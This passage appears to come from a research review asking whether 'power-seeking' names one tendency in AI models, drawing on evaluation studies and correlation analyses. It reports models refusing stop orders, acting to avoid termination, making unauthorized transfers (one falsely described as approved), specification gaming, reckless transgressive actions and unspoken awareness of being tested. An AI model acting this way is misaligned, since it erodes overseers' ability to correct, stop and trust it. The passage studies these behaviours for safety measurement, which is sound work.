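The transfer of credits is not specification gaming if it really keeps the service running, since that is what the user wanted. Whether it could be scheming depends partly on concealment. GLM-5.1 disclosed its transfer and wrote that the finance department would reconcile it later. Gemini Flash did much the same thing but falsely described its unauthorized transfer as approved by finance. As Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out, even a false statement doesn't establish scheming, because it need not be a deliberate deception.

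A model can also protect itself openly. When Azarm and colleagues warned that they would terminate any model with a pass rate below 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to fix earlier failures and wrote that it was doing so to stay above the threshold. That behavior can fairly be called "self-preservation" but not "scheming".

Some evidence suggests that power-seeking and specification gaming should have separate names. Azarm and colleagues tested seven models on 2,800 tasks in total and scored the two separately. GPT-5 mini had the highest average score for specification gaming (0.089) but one of the lowest for power-seeking (0.008). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest for power-seeking (0.060) and one of the lowest for specification gaming (0.009). Across all seven models, the rank correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.04.

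But part of this contrast may come from confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks and sometimes guessed what they required and started on them without instructions. The judge counted some of this as power-seeking, but Azarm and colleagues think much of it was hallucination.

The way they scored responses to stop orders shows how much a score depends on what its label covers. During some tasks, they ordered the model to abandon its work and included a code it had received at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these orders. Refusing to stop seems to fall under their definition of power-seeking, which includes resisting termination, but they scored it separately as "resistance to goal modification". The model's corrected power-seeking score was therefore only 1.03 percent. Counting the refusals would have made it look like one of the most power-seeking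 models in the study.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has separate questionnaire tests for "need for power", a tendency to seek personal impact or control, and "power" as a value, a tendency to treat status and control as desirable ends. Psychologists distinguish the two in people, but Romero and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether the distinction holds for AI systems. Using both names for a language model could therefore be a jangle fallacy.

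### Ambiguous orders, role-play and suspicion of a test

A model that appears to resist control may have misunderstood what its users want. Suppose a user tells a model to finish some problems, then mentions that the computer is about to shut down, without saying whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown matters more. If the model prevents the shutdown, it could be following the first instruction. Schlatter and colleagues reported high rates of sabotage in a 2025 shutdown test that used simple math problems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda indicating that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording explain much of that behavior.

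The rejected stop orders have a similar explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 argued that the order was an attempt at impersonation because it arrived as a user message, not a system message. Azarm and colleagues had no way to send that model a system message partway through a conversation. The model was wrong about the order, but suspicion of strangers who claim authority is often desirable. A fairer test would be to send the order through a channel the model has reason to trust, and to state in advance that stopping takes priority over finishing the task.

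Misunderstanding doesn't explain every case. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's internal activity indicates the model is aware, while taking reckless actions, that they are transgressive. This is evidence that the model recognizes the boundary, but not that it wants power.

A model in an obviously fictional crisis may also be role-playing, acting as a character in such a story would. Written tests are especially open to this. In the steering-vector study, one instruction is to answer as someone who seeks to maximize power and influence, and answers that follow it show only that the model can play the part. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used realistic files and routine tasks to make role-play less likely, but they accept that it could still affect the results.

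Models may also realize that they are being tested. AISI defines evaluation awareness as recognizing an evaluation and changing behavior as a result. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 transcripts out of 1,680 in which a model clearly said it suspected a test, and in ten of those it didn't take the shortcut. But a model can suspect a test without saying so, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of evaluations was significant and not always put into words. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, so searching transcripts for suspicion may become less reliable.

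Test recognition can make "power-seeking" look like a single tendency, as well as changing the measured rates. If some models recognize tests more often than others and behave better when they do, those models will score low on every test of power-seeking. Scores on these tests would then correlate even if taking resources and resisting shutdown were unrelated in ordinary use.

### Do measures of power-seeking agree across models?

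No study seems to have been designed to correlate several measures of power-seeking across models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) comes closest. It scored 24 models on 37 behaviors in 904 conversations, using a language model to rate each response from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better conduct. A single component accounted for 60.2 percent of the variation in the scores, and the average correlation between behaviors was 0.54.

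"Power-seeking" had a loading of 0.74 on this component, close to those for "scheming" (0.78) and "reward hacking" (0.86). "Self-preservation" had a loading of −0.11, although Azarm and colleagues count it as a form of power-seeking. If the component were the only link between the two, they would correlate at about −0.08, so models that did well on one would not do noticeably better on the other.

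Petrova and Burden interpret the negative loading as a sign that better-behaved models are less self-preserving. But on their scale, a high self-preservation score means that the model supports human control. Taken literally, the loading means that models that behaved well elsewhere supported human control slightly less, though with 24 models it is not distinguishable from zero. The test format could also explain it, since their example of a self-preservation test is a question about whether the model would want its off switch removed, which measures an opinion rather than an action.

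The high loadings for scheming, reward hacking and power-seeking don't show that the three terms name one tendency either. Scores on the component correlated at 0.72 with a general index of capability. A single judge also rated everything on the same scale, and this shared format could account for some of the agreement, as with the safety benchmarks.

The pattern was much weaker in a mixed set of evaluations. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on evaluations of reward hacking, scheming, sycophancy and other problems. The average correlation between evaluations was 0.11, and the first component accounted for 28.2 percent of the variation. Models from one developer may differ less than models from nine, which would lower the correlations.

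Jagadeesh and colleagues also changed one kind of behavior to see whether others changed too. They replaced 5 percent of a model's training data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behavior. The model then did better than a comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including one of reward hacking. This is better evidence for a shared tendency than a correlation would be, but the tendency could be good conduct in general, with power-seeking only a small part of it.

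Azarm and colleagues published average scores for five types of power-seeking but no correlations between them. Rank correlations calculated from those averages range from −0.26 to 0.84, with a mean of about 0.27. Self-preservation correlated at 0.71 with resistance to stop orders, which the researchers did not count as power-seeking, but at only 0.04 to 0.16 with three of the four other types they did count. The data cover only seven models and most scores are close to zero, so these correlations can't establish which behaviors should count as power-seeking.

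A proper check would need a multitrait-multimethod matrix that treats each model as an individual. Researchers could measure taking resources, resisting shutdown, avoiding oversight and specification gaming, both in simulated work and through human ratings of transcripts from ordinary use. "Power-seeking" would be a good name for the first three if they correlated more closely with one another than with specification gaming, including when they were measured by different methods. Each simulated task would also need a version with a useless shortcut and a clear statement of which instruction takes priority.

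Such a study would need many more runs per task than existing studies have used. Suppose models take a shortcut in 2 percent of runs on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 24 runs per model on each task, the repeatability of the score is about 0.33, so two tasks whose true rates correlate at 0.8 would appear to correlate at about 0.27. Researchers would need more than 100 models for an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation. With 200 runs, repeatability rises to about 0.81 and the expected correlation to 0.65, so about 17 models would be enough.
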